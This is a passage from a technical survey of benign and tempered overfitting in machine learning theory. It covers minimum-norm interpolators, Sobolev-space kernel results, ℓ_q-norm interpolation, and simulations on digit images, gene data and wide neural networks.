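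When a = 1, the best linear rule gives x₁ the weight E[x₁exp(x₁)]/E[x₁²] = (1/e)/(1/3) ≈ 1.10. In the interpolator's formula, dividing by the squared tail length cancels the label, and the numerator becomes E[x₁] = 0. The interpolator's weight on x₁ therefore tends to zero, and its excess risk tends to 3/e² ≈ 0.41. Its expected loss tends to 1.81, the same as for always predicting zero, compared with 1.41 for the best linear rule.

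This example depends on both the curve and the uneven tails. If the relation is linear, the weighting does no harm, because every weighted least-squares problem has the same solution θ*. If the relation is curved but the tails have nearly the same length, the weights are nearly equal and the two formulas agree. Replacing the tail in the example with independent Gaussian inputs of total variance 1 returns the weight on x₁ to 1.10, and overfitting no longer changes the limiting prediction.

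So a curved relation alone does not make overfitting harmful. But there is no reason to expect real inputs to meet the extra requirement that tail length be unrelated to the rest of the problem. Even in Shamir's basic example with an independent Gaussian tail, the proof requires p to grow faster than n³ ln p, a much stronger condition than the p ≫ n of the linear theory.

Shamir also shows that the result depends on the loss used to measure prediction error. An exact fit has zero training loss under the squared loss, the absolute loss and any other loss that is zero only at the correct label. Training on any of these losses can therefore lead to the same minimum-norm interpolator, although the best predictions on new data depend on the loss.

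Suppose the only head input is the constant 1 and the noise is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The interpolator's prediction converges to the mean label, which minimizes expected squared loss, but the median minimizes expected absolute loss. The expected absolute loss is 0.74 at the mean and 0.69 at the median, so the interpolator is asymptotically optimal for squared loss but not for absolute loss.

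A similar problem arises if the model passes xᵀθ through an invertible nonlinear function f and the labels are f(xᵀθ*) plus noise. An exact fit makes xᵀθ equal f⁻¹(y) at the training points. Because f⁻¹ is nonlinear, noise that averages to zero in y usually doesn't average to zero in f⁻¹(y), which biases the estimate.

### Kernels in a fixed dimension

Kernel regression can have infinitely many features and still be unable to fit the noise without hurting its predictions at new points. The features are all functions of the same d raw measurements. If d stays fixed, more data fills the space with training points, so a new point is never far from one whose noise the regression has fitted.

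Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, prove that overfitting is harmful here for a broad class of smooth interpolators. A Sobolev norm measures the size of a function and its derivatives up to some order m, using averages of their q-th powers. For q = 2, minimizing this norm over exact fits is a form of kernel regression. The theorem covers every interpolator whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible, provided that m lies between d/q and 1.5d/q. With high probability, once n is large enough, the excess risk of all these functions is at least

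Cα^(−qd/(mq−d)),

where the constant C > 0 does not depend on n. The theorem requires label noise at every input, labels with light tails, an input density between two positive constants on a bounded region, and a best predictor that itself has a finite Sobolev norm.

The exponent comes from the width of the spikes needed to fit noisy labels. Neighbouring training points are about n^(−1/d) apart. A spike of width w and height 1 has m-th derivatives of size w^(−m) over a volume of w^d, so it adds about w^(d−mq) to the q-th power of the norm. Placing a spike of width n^(−1/d) at every training point fits the labels exactly and gives a total of about n^(mq/d), so the q-th power of the smallest norm is at most about this large.

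Narrower spikes would add less error, but they have a larger norm because mq is larger than d. An interpolator whose norm is at most α times the smallest possible can narrow most of its spikes by at most a factor of about α^(q/(mq−d)). Each of these spikes fills at least a fixed fraction of the space around its training point, so together they cover at least a fixed share of the input region, however large n is. With d = 3, q = 2 and m = 2, the lower bound on the error is C/α⁶. Doubling the permitted norm lowers this bound by a factor of 64, but adding data doesn't lower it.

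For q = 2, this agrees with the formulas from random matrix theory. The feature variances of such a kernel decay like i^(−2m/d), and the formula for power laws gives a limiting noise term of (2m/d − 1)σ², so the overfitting is tempered. Over the permitted range of m, this term lies between 0 and 0.5σ². The formula replaces the features with Gaussian ones, whereas Karhadkar and colleagues work with the actual functions. Earlier proofs by Rakhlin and Zhai and by Buchholz covered only q = 2 and exact minimizers of the norm. The new theorem also allows other values of q and many losses besides the squared loss.

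The theorem keeps the norm fixed as n grows. Karhadkar and colleagues cite work by Haas and colleagues in which kernel interpolation does converge to the best predictor when the kernel's width is chosen appropriately. This is compatible with the volume argument, because a kernel that changes with n can produce spikes that narrow faster than the spacing between training points shrinks.

### Norms other than the Euclidean one

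An optimizer biased toward a different norm selects a different interpolator from the same data. The ℓ_q norm of a parameter vector θ is the q-th root of the sum of |θⱼ|^q. The ℓ₁ norm is the sum of absolute values, ℓ₂ is the Euclidean norm, and ℓ_∞ is the largest absolute value. Unlike ℓ₂, the others depend on the choice of coordinates, so the strong and weak directions must be individual inputs.

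Barzilai and Shamir prove benign overfitting for every ℓ_q norm with q above 1, including ℓ_∞, when the inputs have independent subgaussian coordinates. In their basic setting, k strong inputs carry the signal and N weak inputs have variance s². Apart from logarithms, the following conditions suffice, together with k ≪ n:

| Norm | Number of weak inputs | Limit on their variance |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ_∞ | N ≫ n | s²N² ≪ n |
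| ℓ₂ | N ≫ n | s²N ≪ n |
| ℓ_1.5 | N ≫ n^1.5 | s²N^(2/3)k^(1/3) ≪ n |
| ℓ_1.1 | N ≫ n^5.5 | s²N^(2/11)k^(9/11) ≪ n |

The proof uses convex duality rather than an explicit formula for the interpolator. Fix the strong weights and let z be the vector of residuals that the weak inputs must fit. By duality, the smallest ℓ_q norm of weak weights that fit z equals the largest value of zᵀa over all vectors a with ‖X_Wᵀa‖_{q′} ≤ 1, where 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. Each entry of X_Wᵀa is a sum of n independent terms, one for each training point. If no entry of a dominates, this sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, with standard deviation s‖a‖₂. Then ‖X_Wᵀa‖_{q′} is close to κ‖a‖₂ for a constant κ, so the smallest norm is about ‖z‖₂/κ.

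The best a might have a few very large entries, in which case the central limit theorem would not apply. Barzilai and Shamir show that setting such entries to zero barely lowers zᵀa, because the noise is spread over many training points and no single residual dominates. So for every q above 1, the norm needed to fit the residuals is proportional to their Euclidean length. If this norm outweighs that of the strong weights, the interpolator's strong weights are close to those of least squares.

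The table shows that a spectrum suited to one norm can fail for another. In the worked example, s²N is 100, well below n = 1,000, but s²N² is ten million. If the ten true coefficients are equal, the approximation above implies that the minimum-ℓ_∞ interpolator recovers only about 5% of each, and its excess risk is about 0.9, compared with 0.027 for the Euclidean interpolator. The ℓ_∞ norm depends only on the largest weight, so the interpolator can put weights up to that size on all 100,000 weak inputs without increasing the norm, and it fits most of the signal with them. Reducing s² to 10⁻⁸ lowers the excess risk to about 0.026. As noted earlier, the optimizer Adam can select the minimum-ℓ_∞ interpolator.

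Adamczak and colleagues show that light tails are unnecessary. For q between 1 and 2, including 2, they need only a bounded fourth moment for the noise and slightly more than 2q′ bounded moments for the rescaled inputs, whose coordinates they assume independent. They also allow unequal weak variances. The noise fitted by the tail then vanishes if n/R vanishes, where

R = (Σ_{i>k} λᵢ^(q′/2))² / Σ_{i>k} λᵢ^(q′).

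For q = 2, this is the effective rank R_k, and the conditions reduce to the known ones. With N equal variances, R equals N for every q, so the noise condition becomes n ≪ N. The conditions also require n to be at most a small constant times N^(2/q′), which is slightly weaker than Barzilai and Shamir's condition n ≪ N^(2/q′).

For the Euclidean norm, slightly more than four input moments are enough. For q = 1.5 the number rises to slightly more than six, and for q = 1.1 to slightly more than 22. It grows without limit as q approaches 1, because the dual norm ‖X_Wᵀa‖_{q′} depends more and more on the largest entries of X_Wᵀa.

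### Why the ℓ₁ norm is different

At q = 1 the dual norm is the largest entry of X_Wᵀa in absolute value. The largest of N sums depends on the extreme tails of their distribution, where the central limit theorem is inaccurate. Whether overfitting is benign can therefore depend on the exact distribution of the inputs, even when all their moments are bounded.

With Gaussian inputs, every entry of X_Wᵀa is exactly Gaussian, so the largest is still close to a constant times ‖a‖₂, and the argument for q above 1 carries over. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (Kur and Pathak, 2026) reviews and re-derives the sharpest result for isotropic Gaussian inputs. If θ* has few enough nonzero entries, the excess risk of the minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator is about σ²/ln(p/n). Wang and colleagues first proved this in 2022, disproving a conjecture that the excess risk could not vanish.

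The decline is very slow. At p = 100n the formula gives 0.22σ², and it falls to 0.1σ² only at about p = 22,000n. But when p is far above n, the minimum-ℓ₂ interpolator learns almost nothing from isotropic inputs, whereas the minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator finds a sparse signal because the ℓ₁ norm favours vectors with few nonzero entries.

That preference also makes it harder to spread the noise over many inputs, because a minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator normally has at most n nonzero weights. An exponent q slightly above 1 spreads the noise over more inputs while still favouring sparse signals. Adamczak and colleagues describe a result of Donhauser and colleagues for isotropic Gaussian inputs and a signal with one nonzero coefficient. With p = n² and such a q, the error falls like σ²/n up to logarithmic factors, compared with σ²/ln n for ℓ₁. Kur and Bizeul later extended the upper bound to symmetric subgaussian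 inputs.

For ℓ₁ itself, the result does not extend in this way. Barzilai and Shamir replace the Gaussian inputs with random signs. One strong input equals 1 or −1, and each weak input equals s or −s, with s below 1. If p exceeds 2n·2ⁿ, every possible pattern of n signs very probably appears among the weak inputs. Some weak input then matches the signs of a at every training point, so

largest entry of X_Wᵀa = s‖a‖₁ instead of a constant times ‖a‖₂.

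By duality, the smallest norm needed to fit the residuals z is ‖z‖_∞/s. The interpolator's strong weight therefore minimizes the largest absolute residual, whereas least squares would minimize the sum of squared residuals. One unusual label can change that weight substantially, however many ordinary labels there are.

In the counterexample θ* is zero, so the strong weight should be zero too. The noise has a random sign. Its size is usually a constant slightly below σ, but with probability 1/n it is larger by a factor of 1 + √(ln n). If each noise value is multiplied by the strong input at the same training point, the strong weight that minimizes the largest residual is halfway between the largest and smallest products.

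With probability at least 1/e, exactly one training point has the larger noise. The midpoint is then at least σ√(ln n)/3 away from zero. Allowing for the small chance that some sign pattern is missing, the excess risk is at least

σ² ln n / 9

with probability at least 1/5. It thus grows without bound along a sequence of problems in which Gaussian inputs with the same covariance would give benign overfitting.

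The bound grows slowly, from 0.51σ² at n = 100 to 1.5σ² at n = 1,000,000. The construction needs more than 10³² parameters at n = 100 and uses noise designed to produce a single outlier. With Gaussian noise, the largest and smallest products would nearly balance, and the error in the strong weight would shrink as n grows. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for ℓ₁ with subgaussian inputs and noise, but leaves open how the interpolator behaves with random signs at ordinary problem sizes.

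Barzilai and Shamir also plot a case of ordinary size, with 75 noisy observations of cos(3z) and 2,000 cosine inputs whose amplitudes decline like 1/j. The minimum-ℓ₁ curve follows cos(3z) much less closely than the minimum-ℓ₂ and minimum-ℓ_∞ curves do. Neither the positive theorem nor the counterexample applies here, because the inputs are all functions of the single number z and so are far from independent.

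## Simulations, real data and neural networks

Most of the theorems and formulas assume that the inputs have convenient distributions, often Gaussian. Simulations and real data show how far the results hold for images, gene measurements and the features inside a neural network.

### One curve fitted with five sets of waves

In the cosine simulation, Tsigler and Bartlett draw 60 points x uniformly between 0 and π. Each label is cos(3x) plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.4, so σ² is 0.16. They fit the same labels with five sets of waves cos(mx), using least squares when there are fewer waves than points and the minimum-norm interpolator otherwise. Their figure shows only the fitted curves, but we can estimate the losses from the formulas above. Always predicting zero has an expected loss of 0.66.

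| Waves | Training error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| m = 1 and 2 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| m = 1 to 3 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| m = 1 to 50 | 0.03 | at least 0.89 |
| m = 1 to 2,000, equal | 0 | 0.65 |
| m = 1 to 2,000, each divided by m | 0 | 0.27 |

The model needs at least three waves to represent cos(3x). With 50 waves the model has almost as many parameters as data points, and the curve swings widely between observations. The value 0.89 comes from Mourtada's lower bound for least squares.

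The 2,000 equal waves add up to a narrow spike at each observation, about π/2,000 wide. Sixty such spikes cover only about 3% of the interval, and elsewhere the fit reproduces neither the signal nor the noise.

Dividing the m-th wave by m makes the curve the sum of θₘcos(mx)/m, whose average squared slope is half the squared length of θ. The minimum-norm interpolator is therefore the curve through the observations with the smallest average squared slope, and it nearly joins neighbouring observations with straight lines. It follows cos(3x) because low-frequency waves can do so with small parameters, and high-frequency waves supply the sharp peaks and dips at noisy observations.

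Tsigler and Bartlett label this last panel "benign overfitting", but by the strict definition it is tempered. At a fraction t of the way between two neighbouring observations, the noise in the straight line joining them has variance ((1 − t)² + t²)σ², which averages two thirds of σ². More data brings the observations closer together without changing that average. The exact formula for variances proportional to 1/m² gives σ², but it treats the waves as independent Gaussian inputs, when they are all functions of the single number x.

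### How well the formulas predict simulated risk

The formulas are accurate when the coordinates are independent. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues ran four checks, including the earlier one with variances 1/i. All four used n = 150, about 3,000 Gaussian inputs, σ² = 0.25 and random true coefficients of equal typical size. They averaged the excess risk over 100 runs for each spectrum.

| Variances | Predicted signal term | Predicted noise term | Predicted excess risk | Measured excess risk |
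|---|---|---|---|---|
| i^(−1/2) | 0.289 | 0.022 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| i^(−1) | 0.015 | 0.069 | 0.084 | 0.086 |
| i^(−3/2) | 0.001 | 0.153 | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| 5 strong, the rest equal | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

As expected, the minimum-norm interpolator loses more of the signal when the variances decline slowly, and noise affects its predictions more when they decline steeply. It does well on both measures with five strong directions and a flat tail.

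Replacing the Gaussian coordinates with random signs made little difference. For variances 1/i, the formula predicted an excess risk of 0.082 and the simulation gave 0.081. Across both kinds of input, with and without a ridge penalty, the formula's largest error was 4.2%, not much more than the sampling error. In the same runs, a ridge penalty of τ = 1.5 did better than interpolation for variances 1/i, lowering the excess risk from 0.082 to 0.058.

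The formulas were also accurate in the fragile example from the theory, where raising n of the n² weak variances makes a benign noise term tempered. At n = 240, with 57,600 inputs, the simulated value of v, which determines the noise term, was 0.151 and the predicted value was 0.148. As predicted, very large changes to a few variances had little effect on v. With n = 200 and 4,000 inputs of equal variance, multiplying k of the variances by up to a million changed v by about k/n.

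### Features of real images

The same study then used 1,797 small images of handwritten digits. The experimenters passed each image through 3,000 random combinations of its pixels, setting negative results to zero, as in the first layer of an untrained neural network. They drew 300 images at a time, fitted pure noise labels exactly, and measured the noise term over all 1,797 images. They also rescaled some of the features' principal directions to test whether the formula predicted the effect. The table converts their values of v into noise terms.

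| Change to the features | Predicted noise term | Measured noise term |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11σ² | 1.27σ² |
| Top 60 variances lowered to the level of the next | 1.04σ² | 0.93σ² |
| 300 weak variances multiplied by 10 | 0.87σ² | 0.89σ² |
| 300 weak variances multiplied by 1,000 | 2.70σ² | 2.66σ² |
| Top 5 variances multiplied by 1,000 | 1.11σ² | 1.28σ² |
| Top 20 variances multiplied by 1,000 | 1.11σ² | 3.44σ² |

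Exact fits to these features are far from benign, even though there are ten times as many features as training images. Part of the measured noise term arises because about one test image in six was also a training image, where the fit reproduces the noise in full. The formula is still within about 13% of the measured value in every row but the last. It also predicts that moderately increasing the 300 weak variances helps, because this makes the tail heavier, but that increasing them a lot makes the noise term much larger.

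In the last row, which is the failure mentioned earlier, the measured noise term is three times the prediction. The 20 strongest directions were already far above κ, so the formula predicts that amplifying them further has no effect. That would be true for Gaussian inputs with the same covariance, so no theory based on the spectrum alone can predict the jump in the noise term.

Laitinen Imanov and colleagues attribute the failure to dependence between the strong and weak coordinates of real images. They ruled out numerical error by solving the regression in two ways and getting results that agreed to ten digits. They did not identify which kind of dependence matters, and amplifying only the top five directions had almost no effect. It is therefore hard to tell from a real data set's covariance whether the formula will be slightly or badly wrong.

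### Kernel fits to noisy labels

Before this theory existed, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) showed in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning* that models other than deep networks could fit noisy data exactly and still predict well. On six data sets of images, speech and text, they compared kernel regression trained to an exact fit with kernel regression stopped early, a common way to limit overfitting. With the Laplace kernel, the exact fit's test error was at most 0.07 percentage points above that of the best early-stopped fit. With the Gaussian kernel, the gap was usually below one point but reached 2.6 points on a text data set.

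Real labels contain an unknown amount of noise, so the experimenters also added a known amount. On MNIST, they replaced 10% of the labels with random digits. One random digit in ten is correct by chance, so even a perfect classifier has an error of 9% on the noisy labels. A classifier with error e on the original labels has an error of 9% + 0.9e on the noisy ones. Solving for e gives the last column below, which shows how much the added noise harmed the classifier. All values are for 15,000 training images.

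| Method | Error, no added noise | Error, 10% noise | Implied error on original labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace kernel, exact fit | 2.4% | 11.4% | 2.7% |
| Gaussian kernel, exact fit | 2.1% | 12.2% | 3.5% |
| Nearest neighbour | 4.6% | 21.2% | 13.6% |
| Vote of five nearest neighbours | 4.3% | 13.1% | 4.5% |

The nearest-neighbour rule also fits every training label, but it gives each new image the label of the closest training image, even when that label is wrong. Its error on the original labels triples. The Laplace kernel fits the same wrong labels, but its error rises by only about 0.3 points.

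The Gaussian kernel loses more, which is consistent with its much faster spectral decay. The faster decay also slows training. Fitting entirely random MNIST labels took 7 passes through the data with the Laplace kernel and 873 with the Gaussian. Even so, the Gaussian kernel does not come close to the catastrophic behaviour that theory predicts for it as n grows in a fixed dimension. With 784 pixels per image, 15,000 examples may be too few for that limit to matter.

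The table reports classification errors. A classifier picks the digit with the largest output, so fitted noise causes an error only when it changes which output is largest, whereas squared loss counts every disturbance to the outputs. The table is therefore compatible with the later conclusion of Mallinar and colleagues that common kernels and neural networks usually overfit in the tempered way.

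In the kernel study, adding 1% label noise to an easily separable data set raised the norm of the exact fit more than tenfold, while the test error stayed close to the best possible. Belkin and colleagues proved that, for Gaussian kernels, if a function fits noisy class labels exactly and its outputs are clearly on the correct side for a fixed share of the data, its norm grows at least like exp(Bn^(1/d)) for some B > 0, where d is the number of raw measurements. Most bounds available at the time increased with a power of the norm, so they became useless as n grew.

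### Real data where a penalty does not help

Cross-validation on a real data set can also show whether its weak directions already penalize the fit enough. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, predicted ten chemical measurements in the livers of 64 rats from the activity of 3,116 genes. They estimated the prediction error by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the rats. With all the genes, the smallest penalty they tried gave the lowest error for five of the ten measurements. For four others a positive penalty was best, but removing it raised the error only slightly. When they used only 50 randomly chosen genes, fewer than the number of rats, a small penalty led to severe overfitting.

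The paper reports the same effect in other genetic data sets. Its explanation, that the many low-variance combinations of genes already act as a ridge penalty, matches the theory. With only 64 rats, the error estimates are rough. The comparison is only between ridge penalties, so it shows that a further penalty didn't help, but not that the interpolator came close to the best linear predictor.

A simulation by Kobak and colleagues shows how the best penalty can fall below zero. It has 64 data points and 1,000 equally correlated inputs, which have variance 101 in one direction and variance 1 in the other 999. The signal lies in the strong direction and contributes ten times as much variance to the labels as the noise. The weak directions act like a penalty of about 1,000, which shrinks the strong coefficient by 13% and adds about 0.18σ² to the excess risk. The noise adds only about 0.08σ².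 A negative τ therefore lowers the risk by offsetting part of this penalty, and the best τ was −150.

They also found a negative optimum on real images. They converted each MNIST image into 2,000 random Fourier features, trained on 64 images at a time, and predicted the digit as a number from 0 to 9. The best penalty was about −80 after excluding the 20 of 100 training sets in which the smallest eigenvalue of XXᵀ was below 100. In those sets, a negative penalty could cancel the smallest eigenvalue and make the error very large. As the penalty was lowered, the average error over all 100 sets fell steadily only until the penalty reached about −35. Anyone using a negative penalty would have to check the smallest eigenvalue first, which can be computed from the inputs alone.

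### Very wide networks as linear models

A neural network's output is not a linear function of its weights, but for a very wide network it can be nearly linear in the range that training explores. Let w₀ be the random starting weights and φ(x) the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at w₀. Then

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + φ(x)ᵀ(w − w₀).

This is a linear model with inputs φ(x) and one parameter for each weight. As in linear regression, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to its starting point w₀. The change w − w₀ is the minimum-norm interpolator of the differences between the labels and the network's initial outputs. Researchers call φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) the neural tangent kernel.

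If the approximation holds, whether overfitting is benign depends on the covariance of φ(x). Bartlett and colleagues consider this promising because the variances can decline slowly under reasonable assumptions and the number of weights is very large but finite. But their theorem does not apply, because the principal coordinates of φ(x) are not independent. They also call the wide-network setting "somewhat unrealistic" and name the extension to deep networks as an important open problem.

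Later results by Tsigler and Bartlett and by Cheng and Montanari remove part of this obstacle by allowing dependent coordinates under certain conditions. Applying them to a particular network still requires a proof that φ(x) satisfies those conditions. The failure on digit features shows that this step matters, since those features also come from a network with a random first layer.

If the number of raw measurements stays fixed, an infinitely wide network has a fixed kernel, and results on standard kernels in a fixed dimension suggest that some of the noise will remain in its predictions. However, some effects of implicit penalties seem to carry over from the linear theory. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* includes an experiment in which zero or negative regularization helps in certain two-layer networks.

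### Networks that learn their features

In practice, networks usually change their features during training, which the linear approximation ignores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, notes that a theorem for networks whose features barely change may explain why training converges at large width but not how the network learns features.

Laitinen Imanov and colleagues took a two-layer network with 128 inputs and 1,024 neurons and trained its first layer with one large gradient step on a target that depended on a single direction of the input. They then froze the features and fitted pure noise exactly on 256 new examples. The step changed the features mostly along one direction, whose variance rose from about 5 to as much as 615.

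| Size of the step | Largest variance | Predicted noise term | Measured noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.13σ² | 1.10σ² |
| Medium | 123 | 1.07σ² | 1.10σ² |
| Large | 447 | 1.01σ² | 1.16σ² |
| Largest | 615 | 0.98σ² | 1.87σ² |

Up to the large step, the noise term barely changed, as the theory predicts for a change in few directions. After the largest step, it nearly doubled, although the formula predicted a slight fall. Many neurons were then close to their maximum or minimum output, so the features were far from Gaussian. This resembles the failure on digit images, where the formula was also too optimistic.

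The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the problem by using new examples for the final fit, which makes the noise in that fit independent of the features. A network trained in the usual way learns its features from the same noisy labels that it fits. The feature matrix X then depends on ε, so the first step in deriving the noise term, which averages over the noise while holding X fixed, is not valid. The signal and noise terms also no longer separate.

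Networks that learn features also lack an agreed substitute for the Euclidean norm. In a linear model, gradient descent started at zero converges to the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Belkin and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that there was no equivalent result for deep networks and that it was unclear how to define a suitable norm for them.

The linear theory can describe fine-tuning. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, first compute the minimum-norm interpolator θ̂₁ of a large related data set. Among the parameter vectors that fit the target data exactly, they then choose the one closest to θ̂₁. The result is θ̂ + Πθ̂₁, where θ̂ is the minimum-norm interpolator of the target data and Π projects onto the directions orthogonal to all the target inputs. The earlier training fills in the part of the parameter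 vector that θ̂ sets to zero. Gradient descent on the target data, started at θ̂₁, converges to the same vector.

Kim and colleagues give exact expected risks for isotropic Gaussian inputs. With p = 1,000, σ² = 0.1, ‖θ*‖² = 1 and 100 target examples, the excess risk is 0.91. Adding 500 related examples, whose true parameters differ from θ* by a vector of squared length 0.1, lowers it to 0.60. The related examples add 0.09 to the risk through their own noise but recover much more of the signal. The features are fixed in this model, whereas a real network can also carry over features from its earlier training.

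Some theorems cover networks that are not linear in their weights. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues cite work by Frei and colleagues on network classifiers trained by gradient descent on noisy linear data, and by Cao and colleagues on two-layer convolutional networks. These results concern shallow networks and classification, where wrong labels do less damage than under squared loss. For deep networks that learn features from noisy labels, there is still no counterpart to the effective-rank condition for predicting whether an exact fit will be benign. Laitinen Imanov and colleagues leave the full training dynamics of feature learning for later work, and Kobak and colleagues say that their results do not explain deep networks.
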